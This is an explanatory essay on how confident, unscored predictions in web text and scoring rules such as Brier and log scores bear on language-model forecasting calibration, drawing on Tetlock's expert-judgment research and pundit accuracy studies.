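# How Confident, Unscored Predictions in Web Text Affect Language Model Forecasts

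## Forecasts, scores and how a language model states a probability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from web text. Much of that text makes claims about the future, and many of these are unscored predictions, meaning public claims that nobody compares with what happened. For example, a newspaper columnist writes that "the government will fall soon". Because "soon" sets no deadline, the claim never becomes plainly wrong. Forecasting sites instead publish resolvable questions, which have a date and criteria that settle the answer, such as "Will the prime minister lose a confidence vote in the lower house before 1 July 2027, according to the official parliamentary record?" If a forecaster answers 15%, anyone can look up the record on 1 July and score that answer. People now ask language models for forecasts too, and the worry is that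 models trained on unscored predictions will give forecasts that are too confident, too hopeful, or too vague to check.

### What makes a prediction checkable

A forecast has to be clear about the event and the degree of certainty. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of each kind of unclear forecast, both from one company's published forecasts for Iran in 2006. One gave a cleric "a fair chance" of joining the Assembly of Experts, which could mean 20% or 80%. The other said the nuclear crisis would likely end with Tehran "backing down", which leaves unclear whether a negotiated settlement would count.

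Vague wording can mislead even the people who agreed on it. In 1951 a board of American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

Forecasting sites write their questions to rule this out. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for defined terms, an explicit date, an authoritative source and a plan for awkward cases. They also include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant say definitively whether the event happened? "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, while a question about whether the country will drop from first place in the IMF's yearly GDP table by 2050 passes, though it covers only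 part of the first question. Pundits have little reason to narrow their claims for the sake of precision. As Tetlock (2015) complains in *Edge Master Class 2015*, they tend to leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood.

Even carefully screened forecasting questions can lack a valid answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, then kept the 1,499 that passed checks for quality, ambiguity and duplication. A human expert tried to resolve 100 of the remaining questions by hand and found that three had no valid answer.

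### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, a forecaster is calibrated at 70% if about seven in ten of the events given that probability happened.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration as a single number. Forecasts are grouped by stated probability, usually into ten groups, and the ECE is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on 60 questions and 45 of the events happen (75%, a gap of 0.15), and says 20% on 40 questions and 10 happen (25%, a gap of 0.05). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

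A forecaster can be calibrated but useless. About 29% of the questions in the set that Bosse and colleagues built resolved Yes, so anyone who answered 29% to every question would have had an ECE near zero without distinguishing any event from any other. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. For example, say two events that happened got 90% and 60%, and two that didn't got 70% and 20%. The event that happened got the higher forecast in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5. Adding five percentage points to every forecast doesn't change the AUC, because it depends only on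 the order of the forecasts.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, a baseline for skill that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) also uses. Organisers of older tournaments often added the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles the score, so the scale must be checked before comparing results. Calibrated 80% forecasts average 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale but 0.32 on the doubled one, the figure in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

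The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The log score penalizes confident misses more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event forecast at 99% doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. If the forecast was 100%, the log penalty is infinite. Researchers usually cap the penalty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) limited every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the penalty at about 6.9.

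Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The proof for his score takes one line. If you believe the chance is q and state p, your expected penalty is

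q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

You control only the first term, which is zero when p = q. If the rule used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, someone who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Counting correct calls doesn't penalize exaggeration either. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an event has a true chance of 60%, one forecaster says 60% and another says 100%. Both call "yes" and are right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

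Proper scoring rules all give the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probabilities, but they can rank other forecasters differently. Suppose events happen 90% of the time. A forecaster who always says 99% averages 0.098 on the Brier score and 0.47 on the log score, while one who always says 70% averages 0.130 and 0.44. Lower is better on both, so the overconfident forecaster wins on the Brier score but loses on the log score. A claim that one model is "better" therefore depends on the score used, and overconfidence in particular looks worse on the log score.

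All of these measures need many questions, because each question has only one outcome. If the true chance is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by only 0.01 in average Brier score. Luck changes the scores on individual questions by much more than that, so the gap reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions.

### How a model comes to state a number

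Developers build a chatbot in stages, of which pretraining is by far the largest. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model to put more probability on the token that came next. The penalty is again the log score, a proper rule, but here it scores predictions of the next token. At the end of the sentence "the government will fall soon", the model's score depends on the probability it assigned to "soon", regardless of whether the government fell.

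Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Post-training turns it into a chat model that answers questions. Developers show it example answers, train it to favour responses that people or other models preferred, and reward it for success on tasks. In a few recent projects, they reward it for good Brier scores on resolved questions. Developers sometimes publish the intermediate versions, so researchers can compare them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B: pretrained only, tuned on example answers, and tuned further on preferences between answers.

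There are three common ways to get a probability out of any of these models.

- **Token probabilities.** Ask "Will the prime minister lose the vote? Answer Yes or No" and read the probabilities the model assigns to each word. If "Yes" gets 0.56 and "No" gets 0.24, with the rest spread over other openings, rescaling gives 0.56 / 0.80 = 70%.
- **Repeated sampling.** A model normally picks each token at random in line with its probabilities, so its answers vary. Ask ten times; seven answers of "Yes" make 70%.
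- **Stated confidence.** Ask for a number, and the model writes "70%".

In practice the three often differ. Yang and colleagues compared stated confidence with ten yes-or-no samples for five models on 100 real forecasting events. Stated confidence had the better Brier score for every model; for OpenAI's GPT-5 it scored 0.165, against 0.239 for sampling. They point to the coarseness of ten samples, which allow only steps of ten percentage points. But this can't fully explain the gap. If each sample were Yes with the model's stated probability, using ten samples would add at most 0.025 to the expected Brier score, about a third of GPT-5's gap. A more likely explanation is that a model whose evidence favours Yes at 65% writes "Yes" nearly every time, particularly if it reasons its way to a verdict first. The samples then measure how consistently the model picks the more likely outcome rather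 than the probability of that outcome.

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as on belief. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open chat models and four sets of factual questions, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text before it. After a bare question, the answers had an average token probability of 0.149. After a prompt that asked for a best guess and its probability, the same answers averaged 0.732. Most of the shift in how token probabilities compared with stated confidence came with the change of instruction. Plausibly, a chat model given a bare question is likely to open with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even when the full sentence would contain the same answer. Forecasting studies can have a similar problem. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities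 of all the tokens in an answer, which partly measures how predictable the phrasing was.

Stated confidence is text, and a model can learn habits of writing numbers just as it learns spelling. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that stated confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100%, and mostly on multiples of five. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-based confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One of the models, Gemma-3-4B, is small and answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so these gaps are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

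*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence is not just a distorted copy of its token probabilities. Stated confidence could be predicted from the model's internal activity, and much of that prediction was independent of the study's other confidence measure. The paper proposes that both measures are incomplete readouts of richer information inside the model. If so, errors in the stated number may come from the readout, and the model may have better information than it reports.

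Much of this work is on factual questions, where confidence means the chance that the model's own answer is right. In forecasting, it means the chance that an event will happen, so a model that is overconfident about trivia is not necessarily overconfident about elections.

### Four faults

Overconfidence means stating probabilities that are more extreme than the outcomes warrant. Optimism means stating probabilities that are too high for welcome outcomes and too low for unwelcome ones. Yes-bias raises the probability of whatever event the question names, welcome or not. Hedging means committing less than the uncertainty justifies, either by moving probabilities toward 50% or by using wording such as "much remains uncertain".

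The invented forecasters below face four equal groups of questions. Each cell gives the probability they state.

| Forecaster | Welcome, 80% happen | Welcome, 20% happen | Unwelcome, 80% happen | Unwelcome, 20% happen | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Optimistic | 90% | 30% | 70% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
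| Yes-biased | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Hedging | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The overconfident forecaster has no other bias. Their forecasts average 50%, which matches the share of events that happen, so they don't lean toward Yes, and they treat welcome and unwelcome events alike. All five forecasters have the same AUC, 0.80. The optimist and the yes-biased forecaster get identical scores, so a standard leaderboard would not separate them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to sort the questions by whether the outcome is welcome, which also requires deciding whom it is welcome to.

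Real question sets make hedging and a bias toward Yes harder to tell apart. Only about 30% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes, so a forecaster who says 40% to everything could be doing either. Asking each question in reverse helps distinguish them. A forecaster who gives 40% to "the government will fall" will give 60% to "the government will survive" if they are hedging, but might give 80% if they are biased toward Yes. Yang and colleagues asked both ways and averaged the results, which improved calibration for four of their five models. They take this as evidence of a bias toward Yes, but the evidence is weak because averaging two answers also reduces random error.

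### Where a fault could come from

Suppose a chat model assigns a 90% probability to events that happen 75% of the time. This overconfidence could come from pretraining text, where confident predictions are common and corrections are rare. Post-training could also have caused it, if the people or models judging the answers rated confident ones higher. Sensational news articles retrieved by a search tool may have influenced the forecasts. Or the researcher's method may be responsible, since a different prompt or a different way of extracting the probability might have given 75%.

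The last two causes are easy to test by changing the articles or the question and asking the same model again. Testing post-training requires a base model and a chat model from the same family. Testing pretraining text requires tracing a model's answers back to documents or training models on altered text, and both take a lot of resources. The causes can also combine. When Kim and Kang repeated their experiment on the base versions of their five models, the prompt had a weaker effect, so an effect that seems to come from the question may partly come from post-training. Post-training could also bring out a way of predicting that the model first learned from columnists, in which case comparing base and chat models would make post-training look like the only cause.

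## How public predictions are made and how they turn out

The suspicion that pretraining text makes models overconfident rests on the claim that people's published predictions sound more certain than they should. Checking this claim is slow, because somebody has to collect the predictions, work out what each one meant and wait for the outcomes. The best-known attempt is Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which ran for almost 20 years.

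### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). At three ratings per question, 82,361 ratings make about 27,450 answers, which may be why Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, count only some 28,000 predictions.

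Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with some simple rules. One rule gave all three outcomes the same chance, and another predicted that recent trends would continue. The average expert did slightly better than the equal-chance rule and slightly worse than the trend rule. Formal statistical models did best. Experts did barely better, if at all, than well-informed people from other fields, but far better than the Berkeley undergraduates Tetlock also tested.

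Collins reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that the questions were hard and the answer options excluded absurd guesses, such as a million per cent growth in GDP, so the chimpanzee benefited from the question writers' knowledge. The objection is fair, but the experts also lost to the trend rule, which is the more useful comparison.

The experts were overconfident as well as inaccurate. Events they were 90% confident about happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. The gap was far larger for dramatic long-range forecasts. Tetlock reports in *The problem with punditry* that optimists gave rosy ten-year scenarios, such as peace in the Middle East, an average probability of 65%, and 15% of these came true. Pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones, such as the break-up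 of Canada, and 12% came true. Both groups expected too much change, so the experts were overconfident but not generally biased toward good news.

Experts' accuracy depended little on their ideology or credentials and more on how they thought. Tetlock called experts who explained everything through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Hedgehogs did worse than chance, while foxes did better than chance and sometimes better than the trend rule. Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. According to LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, they shifted their beliefs by 19% of the amount required by probability theory after a wrong forecast and by 80% after a right one. Foxes shifted theirs by 59% and 60%.

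However, hedgehogs disagreed with one another, so many of their errors cancelled out. Collins notes that the average of their forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes. A large collection of overconfident predictions can therefore contain better information than almost any one of them.

Accounts of the study differ on how much fame mattered. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) says fame was the only factor that consistently separated better forecasters from worse ones, with more famous experts doing worse. That probably overstates its importance, because *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post that goes through the book's results, describes the correlation with fame as mild and the one with style of thought as the strongest. Tetlock's remark that hedgehogs make more mistakes but get more hits on Google may matter more for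 web text, since it would mean that the web overrepresents the worse forecasters.

Tetlock's volunteers were anonymous and answered a questionnaire, so his numbers don't directly measure the predictions experts publish. They might have made bolder predictions if they had an audience to impress.

### Pundits, strategists and economists

Five students and a professor at Hamilton College checked whether 472 predictions came true, all made by 26 columnists, politicians and television commentators between September 2007 and December 2008. Hamilton College's *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study* reports that most of the 26 did no better or worse than a coin flip. But the study had only about 18 predictions per person, and a pundit with 18 predictions needs at least 14 right to differ from a coin flip at the usual 5% significance level. Several of these pundits could have had real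 skill, or been reliably wrong, without the study detecting it.

The students also found that conditional predictions ("if A happens, then B") came true less often. In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist John Cochrane defends hedgehogs on this kind of prediction. He argues that a few firm principles work best for predicting what a policy will do. His example is Milton Friedman, who said in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down. Friedman was right, but Cochrane chose this single example after the outcome was known.

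Samples of stock market forecasts are much larger. CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026) covers 6,582 forecasts of the US market by 68 experts, collected from 2005 to 2012. About 47% were right. The grading was strict enough that a bullish six-month forecast counted as wrong if the market rose by only 1%, because a normal six-month rise is about 4%.

CXO Advisory has also graded predictions made since 2022. By 2 December 2026, 42% of 1,222 predictions were right. Someone who always predicted that stocks would rise would have been right 62% of the time, and someone who always predicted a fall, 23%. The pundits did worse than the first rule mostly because they were too often bearish in a rising market. Among the 21 pundits with enough predictions for a grade, about 47% of calls were bullish. The same mix of calls made at random would have been right about 41% of the time, which matches those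 pundits' actual score. As a group, they showed no sign of knowing when to be bullish.

In other years the error went the other way. *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, cites an analysis of Wall Street strategists' year-end forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The strategists overestimated the index by an average of 26% in the recession years 2000 to 2002 and by 64% in 2008, but underestimated it by 11% in the recovery year 2003. Whether financial commentary is optimistic depends on who is writing and when.

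Bailey and colleagues also rescored CXO Advisory's older forecasts, giving more weight to specific and long-range ones. Accuracy rose for about 37% of the forecasters and fell for the rest. This suggests that the specific and long-range forecasts, which would have been the most useful, were if anything slightly less accurate than the others, though a program assigned the weights by looking for keywords.

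Economists who regularly state probabilities are overconfident too. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes an analysis of 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey that began in 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. The same analysis found little evidence of optimism, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

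Analysts writing on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, judged the same survey more favorably. They found that the forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors on average, but only for forecasts up to a year ahead. The Berkeley researchers counted hits and misses rather than measuring the size of errors, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Why confident and vague predictions pay

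Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, tested whether audiences prefer confidence to accuracy. Smith first wanted to study stock-market pundits, but their predictions rarely had a date when they could be checked, according to Science 2.0. He turned to sport, where every game has a result, and wrote a program that searched more than a billion tweets for predictions about the 2012 baseball playoffs and World Series and the 2013 Super Bowl. Perfect accuracy raised a pundit's popularity by 3.5%, while constant confidence raised it by 17%, Religion News Service reports. That is a large difference, nearly five times, but the study covers one kind of pundit on one platform, and confident people may attract followers for other reasons.

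Editors face a similar choice. Tetlock asks Knowledge at Wharton's listeners to imagine booking a guest to talk about Saudi Arabia. One expert predicts a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years. The other describes forces for and against change and concludes that probably not much will change. The first expert gets the invitation, even though experts like the second are better forecasters on average.

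Pundits could still face consequences for their mistakes later if someone tracked their predictions. The economist Robin Hanson, also replying to Gardner and Tetlock, heard from a reporter that a major media firm in Washington had dropped a large project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. Hanson thinks audiences want other things from pundits, such as entertainment and a clever position to quote. He sees the same indifference inside companies, which often prefer managers who promise more than they can deliver because those managers push their teams harder. This preference is one plausible source of the promotional optimism in corporate text.

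When someone does point out a failed forecast, experts have many excuses. LeCompte lists seven that Tetlock recorded, including that the forecast was nearly right, that it was right but early, and that an unforeseeable shock intervened. Tetlock's experts rarely made the same excuses for their rivals.

Tschoegl and Armstrong offer a more charitable explanation for the hedgehogs' survival. Tschoegl spent six years as an economist in Tokyo, forecasting for fund managers, and noticed that his clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the average. An extreme forecast was useful to them alongside others, but only if it sounded sincere, because they would ignore a forecaster who called his own scenario unlikely. If this is right, some of the confidence in published forecasts is a convention that professional readers know how to discount, but a forecast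 copied onto a web page by itself lacks that context.

Vague wording protects a forecaster better than an excuse does. After the phrase "a serious possibility" confused his colleagues, Sherman Kent proposed giving such terms fixed numerical meanings. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. This works only where writers and readers agree to use the same scale, and newspaper columnists and their readers have no such agreement.

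Vagueness also distorts accuracy records. CXO Advisory leaves out forecasts that are too vague to grade. Bailey and colleagues keep vague forecasts in their sample but give a low weight to any that have no time frame or use a word such as "soon". The accuracy figures for market pundits therefore mostly cover predictions that were clear enough to grade. Nobody can measure the accuracy of the vague ones, so their effect on a model would have to come from their tone.

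### How accurate forecasters write

Tone carries some information about accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs were more likely to call things "certain" or "impossible" and to write "moreover", while foxes tended to write "however" and "although". Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) tested the connection on a large scale in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*.

Their first dataset came from Good Judgment Open, a public site where people give probabilities for questions that can later be resolved and can add a written explanation. The researchers scored each forecaster with the Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and compared the explanations of the best 500 with those of the worst 500. The best forecasters wrote more per explanation (69 words or word-pieces, against 47) and used more numbers, more quotations from outside sources and more statements of uncertainty.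 Their explanations also referred more to the past, used less emotional language and were harder to read.

A simple statistical model, trained to tell the two groups apart from their explanations, associated phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" with the better group, and "there will be" and "will continue to" with the worse group. Classifiers of this kind were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the best text model ranked forecasters using only their first explanation, 67 of its top 100 belonged to the more accurate half. When forecasters were ranked by the score of their first forecast, which requires waiting for the outcome, 62 of the top 100 did.

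The second dataset, 16,044 notes in which financial analysts forecast companies' earnings, gave the opposite result for uncertainty. Zong and colleagues compared each analyst's more accurate forecasts with the same analyst's less accurate ones, and found fewer uncertain statements in the more accurate notes. They suggest that people who generally express more uncertainty are better forecasters, but that any one person is more often right when they feel sure. Analysts who wrote more uncertain statements did tend to have smaller errors, but with only 19 analysts and a correlation of −0.24, this could easily be chance.

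If their explanation holds, a confident sentence suggests both that the writer has better grounds than usual and that the writer may be a poor forecaster. To judge which is more likely, a reader has to know how confident that writer normally sounds, which a single paragraph on a web page rarely shows. Zong and colleagues also studied only forecasts that somebody scored. Confident wording may be even less informative among pundits who don't expect to be scored.

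### Predictions that somebody does score

On a small part of the web, people make forecasts that are scored against outcomes. In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, launched a tournament in which five teams competed to forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team began with 2,400 volunteers and later identified "superforecasters", whose accuracy now serves as a benchmark for language models. Tournaments collect forecasts through polls, where people state probabilities, or through prediction markets, where they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that the advantage of elite crowds over ordinary ones was substantially larger than the difference between markets and polls.

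Regular scoring seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. Gardner and Tetlock describe weather forecasters as one of the best-calibrated professions and credit their habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also get regular feedback, yet they remain overconfident. They answer every quarter rather than every day, and the economy may change too much between surveys for them to learn much from old mistakes.

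A few commentators grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The latest batch did worse, with 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. Brooks (2026) keeps a similar public record in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

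The 48% is hard to interpret. Many of the predictions concern specific, unusual events, such as a company crossing a spending threshold within twelve months, so getting about half of them right could take skill. But the predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The publication also decides for itself which predictions were partly right, though it prints a reason for every verdict. Most of the misses were errors of timing. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. That counted as a miss a year later but has since come true.

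Scored forecasting also produces less prose than the number of forecasts suggests. Zong and colleagues collected 426,909 predictions from Good Judgment Open but kept only 55,099, or 13%, after removing those with little or no written explanation, those not in English or mostly quoted, and those by people who rarely wrote explanations. A columnist's prediction comes with a whole column, so a model's training text would contain fewer words of reasoning per scored forecast than per unscored one.

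### Using models to grade old predictions

Language models could make unscored predictions easier to check. Spicer tested this in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, using a newspaper article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov in which human readers had already found and graded 14 predictions. OpenAI's o1 model extracted 15 predictions, which covered 10 of the 14, and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as the humans. An earlier model, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17 predictions in repeated runs on the same article.

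*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) describes a harder test, using a 2021 essay in which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo imagined each year up to 2026. A human grader judged 19 of the 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The model o3-mini listed 29 predictions, and the grader accepted 23 of them. The grader had overlooked two of those 23, including a sentence that contained the words "I predict".

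The model was much worse at deciding what had come true. It graded only the predictions for 2022 and 2023, on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), and its grades differed from the human's by 0.75 points on average. The human's grades for those years imply that giving every prediction a 2 would have reduced the average difference to about 0.47. The model had no web search, which would have helped, but it also confidently graded a prediction about 2030, which was still in the future. Current systems are far stronger, so these results are a poor guide to what they could do.

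None of these studies estimates how much web text consists of predictions, or what share of those predictions could be resolved. An estimate would require running an extractor on a large random sample of pages and checking which claims have a date and a clear criterion. Asimov's article and Kokotajlo's essay are not representative, because they are unusually full of predictions, most of them explicit. The estimate would also depend on what counts as a prediction. In Kokotajlo's essay, for example, the grader counted "The hype is building", which has no stated criterion and takes its date only from the heading above it.

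## What learning to predict text implies for predicting events

A language model learns from a prediction in the same way as from any other sentence. Because the log score used in pretraining is a proper scoring rule, the model does best by giving each token the probability that a writer would put it there. Whether this is also a good probability for a predicted event depends on what people write about the event and when.

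### One body of text, two rates

Suppose the training text contains one preview and one report for each of many football matches. Every match has a clear favourite, and none ends in a draw. In 90% of previews the writer says the favourite "will win", and in the other 10% that it "will lose". Favourites win 70% of the matches.

A model reads "the favourite will" in a preview and gives "win" a probability of p. Its average penalty is

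−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p),

which is 0.44 at p = 0.7 and 0.33 at p = 0.9, the lowest possible value. Training therefore moves the model from 0.7 to 0.9, although 0.7 is the better forecast. If someone takes 0.9 as the chance that the favourite wins, the expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

Stating 0.7 would give

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

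A forecaster who answers 50% to everything also scores 0.25, so a model that repeats the previews does no better on this measure, even though the previews identify the favourite. Its log score is worse than the 50% forecaster's, at 0.76 against 0.69.

Training on the reports moves the model toward the correct rate, 0.7, because "won" is the next word after "In yesterday's match, the favourite" in 70% of them. A good model can learn both this rate and the one in the previews, because different words come before the predicted word in each. The training penalty doesn't determine which rate the model will use to answer a forecasting question, which is neither a preview nor a report. A model that averaged the two would forecast 80% and score 0.22.

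*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes the same distinction with a biased coin. Probabilities learned from text match the coin's bias only if the text consists of accurate reports of its tosses. Predictions distort the rate even when the people making them know the bias. Someone who knows that a coin favours heads should predict heads every time, because that gives the most correct calls, so their predictions would all be heads. The 90% in the football previews therefore doesn't prove that the columnists are overconfident, since each may think the favourite has a 70% chance and name it as the more likely winner.

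If every columnist were certain, but 70% picked the favourite and 30% the underdog, the model would learn to give the favourite a 70% chance. The individual overconfidence Tetlock measured doesn't distort how often writers say a side "will win" unless they also share a bias.

Written percentages need a further condition to be calibrated, as a reader called Sune explained in a comment on the blogger dynomight's *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023). If a model finishes the same story many times, the frequencies of the endings should be calibrated, provided that stories in the training text end the way real events do. But when a model writes "90%", it is imitating the numbers people write, so those numbers would have to be calibrated too. Tetlock's experts were right about 70% of the time when they were 90% confident. A model that copied their numbers would repeat that error,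 however much the experts disagreed about what would happen. Wagner and Abend still recommend asking models for a number, because a stated probability at least refers to the event rather than to the wording of an answer. That is a good reason to measure stated confidence, but the stated confidence may still be inaccurate.

### How predictions could make forecasts worse

Imitation does more damage when many writers make the same mistake than when their mistakes are random. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and made random mistakes about the rest. A small model trained on text from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The random mistakes were spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common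 one. *Transcendence* (2024) proved that even a model trained on a single expert can beat that expert by giving its most probable answer, if the expert's mistakes are random.

Mistakes that many texts share don't cancel out in training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would split its probability equally between them. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 59%. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, models of that size and smaller generally showed no preference for the truth. The exception was a false rule that changed only one step of the solution, where the correct answer got 56%. If columnists share a tendency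 to overrate favourites, their error resembles the consistent false rule more than the random mistakes. The comparison is loose because a maths problem has one right answer, while forecasting requires estimating how often something happens.

Even when mistakes do cancel, only the answer improves, not the probability. A model that always gave its most probable continuation would pick the favourite in every match. Treating each pick as a 100% forecast gives an expected Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than repeating the previews.

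Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to outperform its sources, even if most people share a misconception. It requires experts to write more about the subjects they understand. This may not be true of pundits, given Tetlock's remark that the worse forecasters get more hits on Google.

Corrections are also rare. Nobody has to retract a prediction as vague as "the government will fall soon". When a correction does appear, it is usually in a separate document, and *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models learn from unordered documents without source labels and rarely see several documents on one subject together. A correction also doesn't change the training penalty for mispredicting the original column's words. Even a model that has read the match result will predict an old preview of the match best by expecting the columnist's mistake.

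Finally, the wording of a question may lead a model to answer as a pundit would. "Will the prime minister survive?" is a typical headline for an opinion column, so a model that is good at continuing text should continue it in a columnist's voice. This is most plausible for base models. Post-training teaches chat models their own style, though they may still draw on what columnists usually conclude.

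### How a model could learn to discount predictions

Reports of results are the most direct remedy for unscored predictions in training text. The first report of a match in training works like a resolved forecasting question, because the model must assign a probability to "won" before that word is revealed, and the log score penalizes it according to the outcome. But this trains forecasting less effectively than a tournament would, because the headline often reveals the result before the sentence that states it, and any later report of the same match tests whether the model remembers the result.

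Reports are also biased, because people write about unusual events more than ordinary ones (*Event knowledge in large language models*, 2022). Suppose each upset gets three reports and each expected win gets one. For every 100 matches, there would be 70 reports of a favourite winning and 90 of a favourite losing, so the model would learn that favourites win 44% of the time. Its expected Brier score would be 0.28, which is worse than if it copied the pundits.

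Larger models seem to overcome some of this bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colour of objects. "Green banana" is a more common phrase in books than "yellow banana", because writers rarely mention the obvious. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that most often appears next to the object's name was right 44% of the time, and earlier small models did no better. The largest GPT-3 model got 82% after seeing five examples. In the PaLM family, larger models gave answers closer to human judgments and slightly further from the phrase counts. The larger models are doing more than counting nearby words, although they may have read sentences that state the colour outright. The result may not carry over to forecasting, because an object's typical colour stays the same, while the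 chance of a government falling changes from month to month.

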